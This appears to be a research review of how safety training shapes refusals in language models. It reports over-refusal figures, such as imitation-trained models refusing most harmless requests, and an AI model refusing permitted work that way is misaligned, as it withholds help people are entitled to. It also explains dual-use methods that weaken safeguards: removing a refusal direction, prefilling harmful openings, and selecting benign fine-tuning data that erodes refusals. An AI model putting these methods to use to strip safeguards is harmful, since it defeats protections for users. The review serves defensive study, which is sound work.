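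The same model can answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models in three ways: imitating replies, imitating replies that reason about safety before answering, and preference training. They tested each model on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests the model answered, then the share of harmless requests it refused.

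| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Imitation | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| Preference training | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

After imitation training, Llama refused 60% of the harmless requests but still answered 48% of the harmful ones. This looks more like a rule based on alarming words than memorization or an understanding of harm, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't test that directly. A model that had memorized its training requests would refuse few requests in either set, while one that had learned what makes a request harmful would refuse the harmful set and answer the harmless one. As with other shortcuts, the training gradients could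 align strongly when a model learns a rule based on alarming words.

Gemma's results show that over-refusal isn't inevitable. When its training replies included reasoning, it refused almost none of the harmless requests, though it still answered 39% of the harmful ones. Preference training reduced harmful answers the most, but it used a somewhat different set of prompts, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

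### What the gradients may be agreeing on

Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so their gradients could align because of the shared wording rather than anything to do with harm. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, replacing helpful answers with refusals for the same harmless prompts nearly doubled the share in the top ten directions, from 29% to 57%. Harmful prompts raised it further, to 78%, which they attribute to an interaction between harmful prompts and refusals.

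That second increase has other possible explanations. The refusals were assigned to harmless prompts at random, so a question about gardening might get a refusal that mentions fraud. The two groups therefore differ both in harmfulness and in how well the replies fit the prompts. Stock phrases could also contribute, because subtracting the mean doesn't fully control for them. If refusals begin in five different ways, their gradients may form five clusters. Subtracting the overall mean leaves the differences between those clusters, which still span only a few directions.

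The source of the refusals may matter too. Chen and colleagues used refusals written by GPT-4o, but Llama 2 already had its own style. When asked for a book on emotional manipulation, Llama 2 originally began its reply with "I cannot fulfill your request". After their training, it began with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Some of the agreement could come from all 200 examples teaching the model GPT-4o's refusal style.

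Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, shows mathematically how a shared opening makes gradients agree. A language model has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it compares these vectors with its internal activity at the last layer. The gradient of the first token's loss with respect to that activity is

*g* = (average of all token vectors, weighted by predicted probability) − (vector of the correct token)

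If every refusal begins with "I", every gradient contains the same subtracted vector, whatever the user asked for. The gradients then point in similar directions unless differences in the first term outweigh that shared vector. This analysis covers only the first token of the reply and doesn't measure how much the later tokens contribute.

The wording of refusals by Zhang and colleagues' repaired models also fits this objection. When they asked the repaired Llama 3.1 how to make a pipe bomb, it declined and added "Please follow safety guidelines", which is nearly how its one training example ends. But it adapted the refusal to the request, so it wasn't only repeating a memorized reply.

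Another problem is that gradients can have low rank without having a high signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose half of a group's gradients are (3, 0) and half are (−3, 0). They all lie along one line, but their mean is zero, so the GSNR and the coherence score are also zero. Chen and colleagues' figures rule this out for their refusals, because subtracting the mean made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues' similarity score doesn't change when a gradient's sign is reversed, so it can't detect this kind of cancellation.

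Both studies also used models that companies had already trained to refuse. Such a model may need only small adjustments, and the gradients for those adjustments may agree with each other either more or less than the gradients in its original safety training did.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched base models, the starting point for refusal training, for refusal circuits, which are small sets of components that can produce refusals on their own. The base models refused between 16% and 48% of a set of harmful requests. In each model, they found a circuit with less than 1% of the parameters that refused all of these requests when it operated alone. With the circuit removed, the model refused none. These results don't show that the circuits recognize harm, because a circuit that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also pass this test.

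If base models already have a weak tendency to refuse, safety training could begin by strengthening it. Examples about burglary and fraud would then need a similar adjustment from the start, so their gradients would point in similar directions. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues tracked circuits, not gradients.

The circuits also changed during safety training. In Llama 3, the overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% initially to 78% after 20 checkpoints. Within a single checkpoint, separate searches found circuits that shared only 26% of their components. The model apparently has several ways to produce a refusal, so a gradient measured late in training may act on different components from one measured early.

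### From shared gradients to a refusal direction

Whether gradients agree while a model learns a behaviour is a separate question from where the behaviour is concentrated in the trained model. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal was concentrated in a single direction in a model's internal activity. They computed this "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average activity on harmful prompts. Removing the activity along this direction suppressed refusals and left most of the model's other abilities intact.

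For example, if the activity is (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), removing the direction leaves (0, 4). Nguyen and colleagues note that later research found several independent directions that affect refusal, so the original direction is best treated as an approximation.

Labunets found that in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, training steps on the first token of refusals changed the model's internal activity in ways that partly matched the refusal direction. Labunets measured how concentrated the gradients were using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 when all the gradients lie along one direction and higher when they are spread out.

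The stable rank of the first-token targets is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if four openings are equally common. Labunets predicted that varied openings would also spread out the gradients and make the refusal direction harder to exploit. The experiments supported this, since more varied openings could raise the stable rank of the gradients, and removing a single direction then suppressed fewer refusals.

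This result fits poorly with the durability claim. The mean gradient lies along one direction, and no direction can hold a larger share of the gradients' total squared size than 1 divided by the stable rank. The coherence score for the same gradients therefore can't exceed that value, which is 0.25 at a stable rank of 4. Varied openings reduced the maximum possible agreement between gradients, yet the refusals became harder to remove. But Labunets removed them by editing the model's internal activity, and later training might have a different effect.

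How much refusal depends on a single component varies with the training method and the model. Nguyen and colleagues ran each model on a harmful prompt but replaced one component's activity with what it had been on a harmless prompt. An effect of 1 means the replacement moved the model all the way from refusing to complying, and a negative effect means it strengthened the refusal. In Llama trained on replies with reasoning, one block in a late layer had an effect of 0.90. In Llama trained by plain imitation, the dominant component was an attention head with an effect of −0.33, so it normally worked against refusal. Preference training spread the effects over several blocks.

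In Gemma, both plain imitation and preference training produced effects of 0.24 to 0.47 across all the components examined. Refusal was spread about equally in the two models, but one answered 44% of the disguised harmful requests and the other only 3%. Spreading refusal across more components evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse more harmful requests.

### Can refusals be both broad and easy to remove?

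As a simple model, suppose a network has one internal signal for how alarming a request sounds and refuses when *w* times this signal is greater than 1, where *w* is a weight that training can change. The signal is 0.5 for a plain request for burglary advice, 0.4 for a harmless question about killing a computer process, and 0.1 for the burglary request rewritten as a riddle.

At *w* = 1, the network answers all three. Every refusal example in safety training pushes *w* up, so their gradients all have the same sign. When *w* reaches 3, the products are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3. The network then refuses plainly worded harmful requests on any topic, even topics absent from its training. It also refuses the computer question but still answers the riddle. If later training lowers *w* to 1.5, the products fall to 0.75, 0.6 and 0.15, and all the refusals disappear together.

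This is an inference about a possible mechanism, but several findings fit it. Training on one refusal can restore refusals on many topics, as raising *w* would. Zhang and colleagues also repaired a damaged model by changing it only along the top 20 patterns of that refusal's gradient. When they scaled the change beyond about 1.2 times its standard size, the model began to refuse harmless requests, as the simple network does when *w* is too high.

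Whether refusals last would still depend on the data used in later training. For example, every refusal survives if training on recipes doesn't change *w*. Zhang and colleagues didn't fine-tune their repaired models again to see how long the restored refusals would last, and Chen and colleagues didn't test later training either.

Yu and colleagues found some evidence that safety training concentrated in a small part of a model can still protect it broadly. They trained only a small refusal circuit in each of three base models. Compared with training all the parameters, this lowered the average attack success rate by 2.3 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.5 points with direct preference optimization. It also cut refusals of harmless requests by 58% on average. Before this training, removing the circuit from the Llama 3 base model had raised its attack success rate from 48%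 to 91%, while removing the same number of random components had a much smaller effect.

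## Why training changes mostly the first words of a refusal

Refusal gradients tend to agree across requests, but this agreement doesn't determine which words of a reply training changes most. There are several theories about why the changes stay near the beginning. One depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, but the noise comes from differences between attempts at the same request rather than between requests.

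### Measuring token depth

Qi and colleagues measured token depth in Llama 2 and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters. They started with 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer from a model whose safeguards no longer worked. Then they gave the base model and the safety-trained model the same request and the same first words of the harmful answer, and compared their predictions for the next token. At position *k*, the difference is

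KL( π_aligned(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) )

where *x* is the request and *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the part of the answer before position *k*. In both model families, this divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts its continuation in much the same way as the base model.

A second experiment shows how much an opening can achieve by itself. Qi and colleagues supplied the first words of a refusal to base models, which had no safety training, and let them finish the reply. These are the shares of harmful replies:

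| Opening supplied | Llama 2 base model | Gemma base model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Base models are trained on enough text to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little except the opening of its replies. The safety-trained Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

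The divergence reflects both safety training and the trained models' having learned to answer as assistants. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who found that tuned and base models also differ less later in a response when the topic isn't safety. Part of the early peak may therefore come from how assistants usually start a reply.

Qi and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change mostly the first words of a refusal, but for different reasons. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates human replies, and people don't naturally write replies that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies. Once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

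### Harm information

Young (2026) formalizes the reinforcement learning half of this explanation as a theorem in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* The theorem covers training that lowers a reply's expected harm while penalizing divergence from the base model. A fixed rule scores the harm of every finished reply from 0 to 1.

Let *h*ₜ be the expected harm of a reply given its first *t* tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might finish it. For example, *h*ₜ might be 0.3 before the reply starts, 0.05 after "I" and 0.01 after "I cannot". Each token can raise or lower *h*ₜ, but the average change over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

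The harm information *I*ₜ is the average squared change in expected harm when token *t* appears:

*I*ₜ = E[(*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁)²]

The changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information across all positions adds up to the total variance of the harm score. If the opening accounts for 95% of that variance, the rest of the reply accounts for only 5%.

Young then derives the gradient of expected harm. The contribution of position *t* is

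*G*ₜ = E[Cov(*h*ₜ, ∇ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎))]

The second term inside the covariance is the direction that moves the parameters to make the chosen token more likely. A covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. If some next tokens lead to more harm than others, the covariance can shift the parameters to make the more harmful tokens less likely. If every choice leaves the same expected harm, *h*ₜ doesn't vary and the covariance is zero.

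If the first *k* tokens settle whether a reply is harmful, expected harm stays constant after position *k*, and later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls *k* the harm horizon. In less extreme cases, the size of a position's gradient contribution is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information, *I*ₜ, so cutting *I*ₜ to a quarter halves the largest possible contribution.

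Young also predicts that when the weight on harm, λ, is small, the KL divergence between the trained and base models at position *t* will be at most on the order of λ²*I*ₜ. Training should therefore change the model little at positions with little harm information, though it may also have little effect at positions with a lot.

### A two-word illustration

To see what the theorem implies for signal and noise, suppose a reply has two words, and the first alone decides whether it is harmful. The model refuses with probability 0.9 and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.1. A refusal gets a reward of 1 and a harmful answer gets 0. Training subtracts the mean reward of 0.9, a common way to reduce noise, which leaves 0.1 for a refusal and −0.9 for a harmful answer.

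Let one parameter be the log-odds of opening with a refusal. The gradient from one attempt is the adjusted reward times the derivative of the chosen word's log-probability. That derivative is 0.1 for a refusal and −0.9 for a harmful answer, so the two possible gradients are

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.81.

Both are positive. A refusal makes the model slightly more likely to refuse again, and a harmful answer makes it much more likely to refuse next time. The mean gradient is

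0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

and its variance is 0.0657 − 0.0081 = 0.0576. The GSNR is therefore 0.0081/0.0576, or about 0.14.

The second word is equally likely to be either of two words, such as "this" or "that", and doesn't affect harm. The derivative for its parameter is 0.5 or −0.5, whatever the reward. Positive and negative gradients cancel on average, so the mean gradient is 0. The gradient's variance is the average squared reward times the squared derivative, 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225, and the GSNR is 0.

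With a batch of 100 attempts, the gradient is 0.09 for the first word, with a typical error of 0.024, and 0 for the second, with a typical error of 0.015. Training therefore moves the first word's parameter steadily and the second's only at random. In this sense, a signal-to-noise account of token depth holds for reinforcement learning. A larger batch would reduce the random movement but would not make the second word safer.

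### When the opening doesn't settle everything

The strict form of Young's theorem assumes that the first five words of a response settle how harmful it is, which can't quite be true. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the assumption holds only if no possible continuation could change the harm score. But then refusing after five harmful words wouldn't lower the score, and there would be no reason to train a model to do it. If refusing at that point does reduce harm, later words must carry some information about harm.

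The experiments also suggest that a reply's opening doesn't fully determine whether the reply is harmful. The two base models still gave harmful replies in 16.4% and 8.7% of cases when the reply began with "I cannot". When Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained Llama 2 the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 57.0% of the finished replies were harmful. The rest either switched to refusing or stayed below the judge's threshold for harm. The outcome for any single request may have been more predictable than this average suggests.

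The gradual version of the theorem is therefore the useful one. To see what it implies, suppose the model from the illustration changes course after a harmful opening with probability *q* = 0.05, and count a reply that changes course as harmless. If the model opens with a refusal with probability *p*, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Its gradient has size *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) with respect to the log-odds of opening with a refusal, and (1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) with respect to the log-odds of changing course.

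| Probability of opening with a refusal | Gradient for the opening | Gradient for turning back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.005 |

When the model usually opens with a harmful answer, the gradient for turning back to a refusal is half as large as the gradient for the opening. By the time the model refuses nine times in ten, the gradient for turning back is only about one eighteenth as large. The model can learn to turn back only from replies that start badly, and training makes those replies rare. This matches the explanation that Qi and colleagues gave in words, and it doesn't assume that the opening determines the rest of the reply.

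Young's prediction about KL divergence also assumes that each position has its own parameters. Real language models use the same parameters at every position, so an update that makes "I cannot" more likely at the start can also change the twentieth word. An appendix extends the theory to shared parameters. In that version, the trained model can differ from the base model beyond the harm horizon, but the difference is not correlated with harm.

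Young therefore proposes a test, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't carry it out. Researchers would compare the two models deep inside harmful replies, measuring the KL divergence and the probability of returning to a refusal. If the divergence is clearly above zero but the trained model is no more likely to return to a refusal, the late changes are a side effect. A KL divergence above zero at late positions therefore doesn't by itself show that safety training reaches them.

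### Supervised training gives every token a loss

The theorem doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where each token of the target reply has its own loss whether or not it affects harm. For example, if every training refusal uses "that" for the harmless second word in the illustration, a model that gives "this" and "that" equal probability gets a gradient of size 0.5 from every example, with no variance. In reinforcement learning, the same word had a mean gradient of 0.

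Direct preference optimization can concentrate the average gradient on the first words or spread it across the whole reply, depending on where the replies come from. If the model being trained writes both replies in each pair and people choose between them only by harm, the later words have the same distribution in preferred and rejected replies once the opening has determined whether a reply is harmful. Their gradients then cancel on average at the start of training. If another model writes the preferred replies, their style may differ throughout, and the later words then have a nonzero average gradient even when they don't affect harm.

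Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that gradients weaken at later token positions in supervised, preference and reinforcement learning. They reason that early tokens have shorter chains of dependence and influence all the predictions that follow, whereas a later token contributes mainly to its own prediction.

Neither reason clearly supports their conclusion. They define the gradient at a position as the gradient of that position's loss alone, so an early token's influence on later losses doesn't count toward it. A late token's loss passes through the same number of layers as an early token's, and it depends on more of the preceding text, which gives it more routes to the shared parameters.

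They measured the predictions of finished models rather than gradients during safety training. In Llama 3.1, the divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the first positions to about 0.5 later, which confirms the pattern Qi and colleagues found. They also counted "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, and interpreted them as signs of incomplete learning. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 at the first positions and 35 later.

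Base-favored tokens become less common later in the reply, which is hard to reconcile with the interpretation that they mark places where safety training was incomplete. If they did, they should become more common. A simpler explanation is that probabilities add up to 1, so when training raises the probability of "cannot", the combined probability of the other tokens has to fall. Base-favored tokens will therefore appear wherever the two models differ, including where training worked well.

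*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on "autoregressive consistency", a language model's tendency to continue a reply in the way it began. After "I cannot fulfill your", the base model already gives "request" a high probability, so training has little left to correct.

In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the correct token's raw score has size 1 minus the token's probability. An "I" with a probability of 0.05 gets a gradient of size 0.95, while a "request" with a probability of 0.99 gets one of size 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, each of those tokens contributes an amount at most proportional to √(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient of the model's parameters. They prove a similar result for direct preference optimization. They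 also show that the later tokens' gradients stay small over many steps, provided that the parameters don't move too far in total.

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring the probabilities that two Llama base models assigned to the words of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, as the theory requires. However, they say this supports only a softer version of the assumption, and they argue that probabilities around 0.5 are high for open-ended text.

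The proof assumes the model is nearly certain of the correct token, and a probability of 0.5 is far from that. The factor √(2ε)/(1 − ε) is 0.14 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, but 2 when it gives 0.5, so at 0.5 the factor doesn't shrink the gradient. The gradient with respect to that token's raw score (its logit) still has a size of 0.5, about half that for a very surprising opening word.

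Refusals also contain many more later words than opening words. One of Llama 2's refusals to a burglary request is 325 tokens long. If the first five tokens had gradients of size 0.95 each and the other 320 had gradients of size 0.5, the sizes would total about 5 for the opening and 160 for the rest. Unless the later gradients largely cancel each other out, predictability alone doesn't explain why training changes mostly the opening.

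### Where the accounts disagree

These theories give different predictions for a word that comes late in a reply:

| Late word | Harm information (Young) | Weakening by position (Bach and colleagues) | Predictability (Lyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to predict, irrelevant to harm | No average signal | Weak signal | Weak signal |
| Hard to predict, irrelevant to harm | No average signal | Weak signal | Strong signal |
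| Hard to predict, decides the harm | Strong signal | Weak signal | Strong signal |

The theories disagree less if each applies to a different kind of training. Young's account suits reinforcement learning, while Lyu and colleagues analyze supervised training and direct preference optimization. But Bach and colleagues apply their explanation to all three, so it should hold wherever the decisive word appears.

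*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a system that assesses a conversation before deciding how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the word that states the decision, and then fades. This pattern fits Young's idea that training changes a model most where it decides about harm. It also fits the explanation based on predictability, since that word is presumably the hardest to guess. It counts against the idea that early positions always change most, although the training method may have contributed to the pattern.

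None of these papers measures the size of the gradient at each position while a base model learns to refuse, which would be the most direct evidence. Young derives a formula for this gradient size, and Lyu and colleagues prove limits on it. Qi and colleagues measured it by position, but during later fine-tuning of models that already refused. The first few tokens had the largest gradients in that setting because the new data contradicted the openings those models had learned.

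### Gradient size and gradient agreement

Even a complete set of gradient sizes wouldn't show whether safety examples push a parameter in the same direction. Suppose two requests produce gradients of 3 and −3 for a parameter at the first word, and gradients of 0.1 and 0.1 at the tenth. The gradients at the first word are larger but cancel, so their coherence score is 0, while the small gradients at the tenth word have the same sign and score 1.

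The GSNR of 0.14 in the illustration compares different attempts at one request, so it doesn't measure agreement between requests either. The mean gradient could be 0.09 for every harmful request the developer has collected, and the requests' gradients would then match perfectly once averaged over enough attempts. The model would learn to open every reply with a refusal but still learn almost nothing about turning back. Shallow token depth therefore doesn't imply that a model has memorized its training requests one by one.

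Agreement between gradients might even help make supervised training shallow. Labunets showed that refusals with the same opening tend to have similar gradients there. Their later words differ between a request about burglary and one about fraud, so the later gradients may partly cancel. That would explain how 320 later tokens could have less effect than five early ones. This is nearly the opposite of the gradient explanation of fragile refusals, because the changes would stay near the beginning, where agreement is highest. Researchers could test this idea by calculating a coherence score for each token position during safety training, starting from a base model.

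### Training the later words

If the later words of a refusal change little because the training data teaches the model little about them, better data should fix the problem. Qi and colleagues tested this by further training the safety-trained Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests. In half of the safety training, the model saw a request followed by up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and had to continue with a refusal. The other half used ordinary refusals. The researchers also trained the model on harmless instructions to help preserve its other abilities.

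The divergence from the base model rose substantially at later positions. Since KL divergence can't distinguish safer changes from more harmful ones, Qi and colleagues also tested behaviour. They varied the longest harmful opening used in training, then measured how often the model completed harmful answers from openings of different lengths:

| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens in test | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
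|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

Training on short openings protected the model mainly against short openings. Training on openings of up to 100 tokens protected it nearly as well deep in the reply as near the start. The model learned these late refusals easily from a few hundred examples, which is evidence against a strong, built-in weakening of gradients with position. Its score on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

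Both Young's theory and that of Lyu and colleagues can explain the improvement. In Young's theory, the new data train the model in situations it would rarely reach by itself. In the theory based on predictability, a refusal in the middle of harmful instructions is very surprising, so it produces a large gradient. The result supports the general diagnosis but doesn't favour either theory.

Lyu and colleagues added two comparisons. They trained Llama 2 on ordinary refusals alone, on refusals after a harmful opening, or on refusals after harmful text at whichever of 32 randomly chosen points in the reply would be hardest to recover from. These are the attack success rates after 50 tokens of harmful text:

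| Safety training | Harmful text at the start of the reply | Harmful text further into the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied points | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Adding more ordinary refusals to the training data didn't solve the problem, so the improvement depends on what the model has to recover from. Training on harmful openings also helped somewhat when the harmful text came later, which suggests that the model learned something about the state of the reply as well as its position. Position still mattered, because training with harmful text at varied positions worked much better on the later text. The scoring crudely counted any reply without a common refusal phrase in its next 50 tokens as harmful, so these percentages aren't comparable with those of Qi and colleagues.

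Young derives a training objective that works on the same principle. It adds a penalty at every position where the model, given a harmful beginning, is unlikely to produce a word such as "Sorry". In the ideal solution, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of such a word. If the base model would produce one with probability 0.01, a penalty of 3 raises this to about 0.17. Young also allows the penalty to shrink with depth. If it shrinks by 10% per token, the probability at the twentieth token is only about 0.015. Protecting late positions therefore requires a penalty that stays strong, which moves the model further from its base version throughout the reply.

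Bach and colleagues tried to correct the later words by suppressing base-favored tokens. While a Llama 3.1 model was writing, they lowered each such token's score in proportion to how much more the base model favored it. Harmful completions from a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most of the model's other abilities hardly changed. But the method changed every position, so the result doesn't show that the later ones were responsible. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), reports that a related penalty during training reduced harmful completions from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen 2.5. In Llama 2, the penalty did about as well as the recovery examples from Qi and colleagues (0.5% against 0.8%).

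### Token depth and durability

Recovery training also made refusals somewhat more durable. After fine-tuning on harmless summaries, the attack success rate was 2.1% for the model with recovery training and 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 55.2% and 88.9%. This may be because recovery training affected tokens deeper in the response, but the model had also received extra safety training, and Qi and colleagues did not compare it with a model given the same amount of training on ordinary refusals.

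They tested the importance of the opening more directly by protecting it during later fine-tuning. Their method reduces a token's gradient as the fine-tuned model's probability for that token rises above the original model's. If the probability has risen tenfold, the strong setting for the second to fifth tokens leaves 2% of the gradient, and the weak setting for later tokens leaves 89%.

With this protection, fine-tuning Llama 2 on the harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6%. Using the weak setting everywhere gave 86.2%, and using the strong setting everywhere gave 0.5%. But the strong setting also prevented useful learning when applied everywhere. Accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting a few early tokens was therefore enough to preserve most refusals without blocking the new task.

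This doesn't prove that position itself matters, since most refusal words also appear among those early tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead selected the 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "provide", whose probabilities were highest relative to the base model when a safety-trained Qwen 2.5 responded to harmful requests. Raising the scores of these tokens at every step cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the original 50 increased the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid a harmful answer without them. Keeping their probabilities close to their original values at every position also helped preserve refusals during later fine-tuning.

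For harmless data, much of the apparent benefit of protecting the opening came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which Qi and colleagues had also done. On the summaries, ordinary fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 23.4%, and protecting the opening without the gradual start gave 23.1%. The gradual start alone reduced the rate to 3.8%, and using both reduced it to 3.2%. On the harmful examples, the gradual start alone had no effect, but protecting the opening without it reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 29.1%.

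## How later fine-tuning removes refusals, and which examples do it

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found that very little further training can remove a model's refusals. Ten examples were enough to compromise a model's safety, according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Hsiung, Pang and colleagues later fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers from the 2023 study, and the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from 0% to 75% (*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, 2025).

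The 2023 study also found that fine-tuning on benign instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, weakens refusals. A company that screens its customers' training data for harmful text would probably accept both.

In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson looked for the harmless examples that weaken refusals most when a model is fine-tuned on them. They compared each example's gradient with two reference gradients, one from harmful requests with harmful answers and one from the same requests with refusals, using only the first ten tokens of each answer. An example scored high if its gradient pointed toward the first and away from the second, so training on it should make harmful answers more likely. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on their 100 highest-scoring examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13%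 for 100 random ones. A disproportionate number of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions.

### Size, alignment and agreement

Later attempts to predict which examples do damage rely on three properties of gradients that are easy to confuse. Size is the length of an example's gradient. Alignment is how closely that gradient points in a direction researchers have linked to harmful or safe behaviour. Agreement is how closely the training examples' gradients match one another.

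A model with two parameters shows that neither the size of the examples' gradients nor their agreement determines by itself whether training weakens refusals. Suppose the gradient of the refusal loss is (0, 1), so raising the second parameter weakens refusals. A later example with gradient (10, 0) has a large gradient, but a small training step on it doesn't affect refusals. An example with gradient (0, −1) has a gradient a tenth of the size, but a step on it weakens refusals because it raises the second parameter. Two examples with gradients (5, −1) and (−5, −1) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92. Their average is also (0, −1), so training on them together weakens refusals as much as training on the small example does.

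### Do large gradients do more damage?

To test the effect of gradient size, Bach and colleagues calculated the length of the gradient for examples in the Dolly dataset. They then fine-tuned two models separately on three sets of 3,000 examples: those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median length, and a random sample.

Besides the attack success rate, they measured how easily refusals break when the model's parameters change. This measure comes from ShengYun Peng and colleagues, who found in 2024 that small random changes to the parameters left refusals intact, but that safety collapsed abruptly once the changes passed a certain size. They called the region where refusals survive a safety basin.

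The safety-basin score, VISAGE, estimates the size of that region. Researchers shift the parameters many times in random directions, subtract the attack success rate after each shift from 100%, and average the results, leaving out any shift that brings the rate to 100%. For example, if three shifted copies have attack success rates of 5%, 10% and 60%, the score is (95 + 90 + 40)/3 = 75. Bach and colleagues used 100 random directions and set the range of distances separately for each model, so the score is better for comparing treatments of one model than for comparing models. Fine-tuning also doesn't move the parameters in random directions, so a small shift can still take them out of a wide basin.

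| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5: basin score | Qwen 2.5: attack success rate | Llama 3.1: basin score | Llama 3.1: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage in both models, even though their answers averaged only about 12 tokens, compared with about 55 for examples with mid-sized gradients.

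In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in sequence. Choosing examples with small gradients instead of middling ones lowered the average attack success rate by 1.8 to 5 percentage points, but it also lowered performance on the tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. They conclude that damage rises steadily with gradient size, but they compared small with middling gradients in one experiment and middling with large in another.

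In the four-task experiment, the attack success rate also varied with the choice of later training examples and the order of the tasks. Qwen 2.5 had an average rate of 36.7% after ordinary training, 31.1% after training on a random fifth of the examples, and 10.2% after training on the fifth with mid-range gradients. For Llama 3.1, the rate with random examples was 31.9% in the original task order and 7.8% when medical questions came before mathematics instead of after.

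### Why clipping didn't help

Gradient clipping limits how far the model moves in one step by shrinking any batch gradient that exceeds a set length. In Qwen 2.5, Bach and colleagues lowered the limit from 1 to 0.5, which reduced the attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. A limit of 0.1 gave 32.4%. They infer that examples with large gradients do damage through what they teach rather than through the size of the steps.

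Gradient clipping fails as a remedy here, but it is a poor test of that inference because it normally scales the batch's average gradient, which doesn't change how much each example contributes to the direction of the step. If two examples have gradients of (16, 0) and (0, 4), their average is (8, 2). Clipping that average to length 1 gives about (0.97, 0.24), so the first example still has four times the influence of the second.

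The optimizer further weakens the test. Bach and colleagues used a version of Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If nearly every batch's gradient exceeds the limit, a tighter limit shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, and Adam's rescaling largely undoes this. Removing an example, by contrast, takes its gradient direction out of the average.

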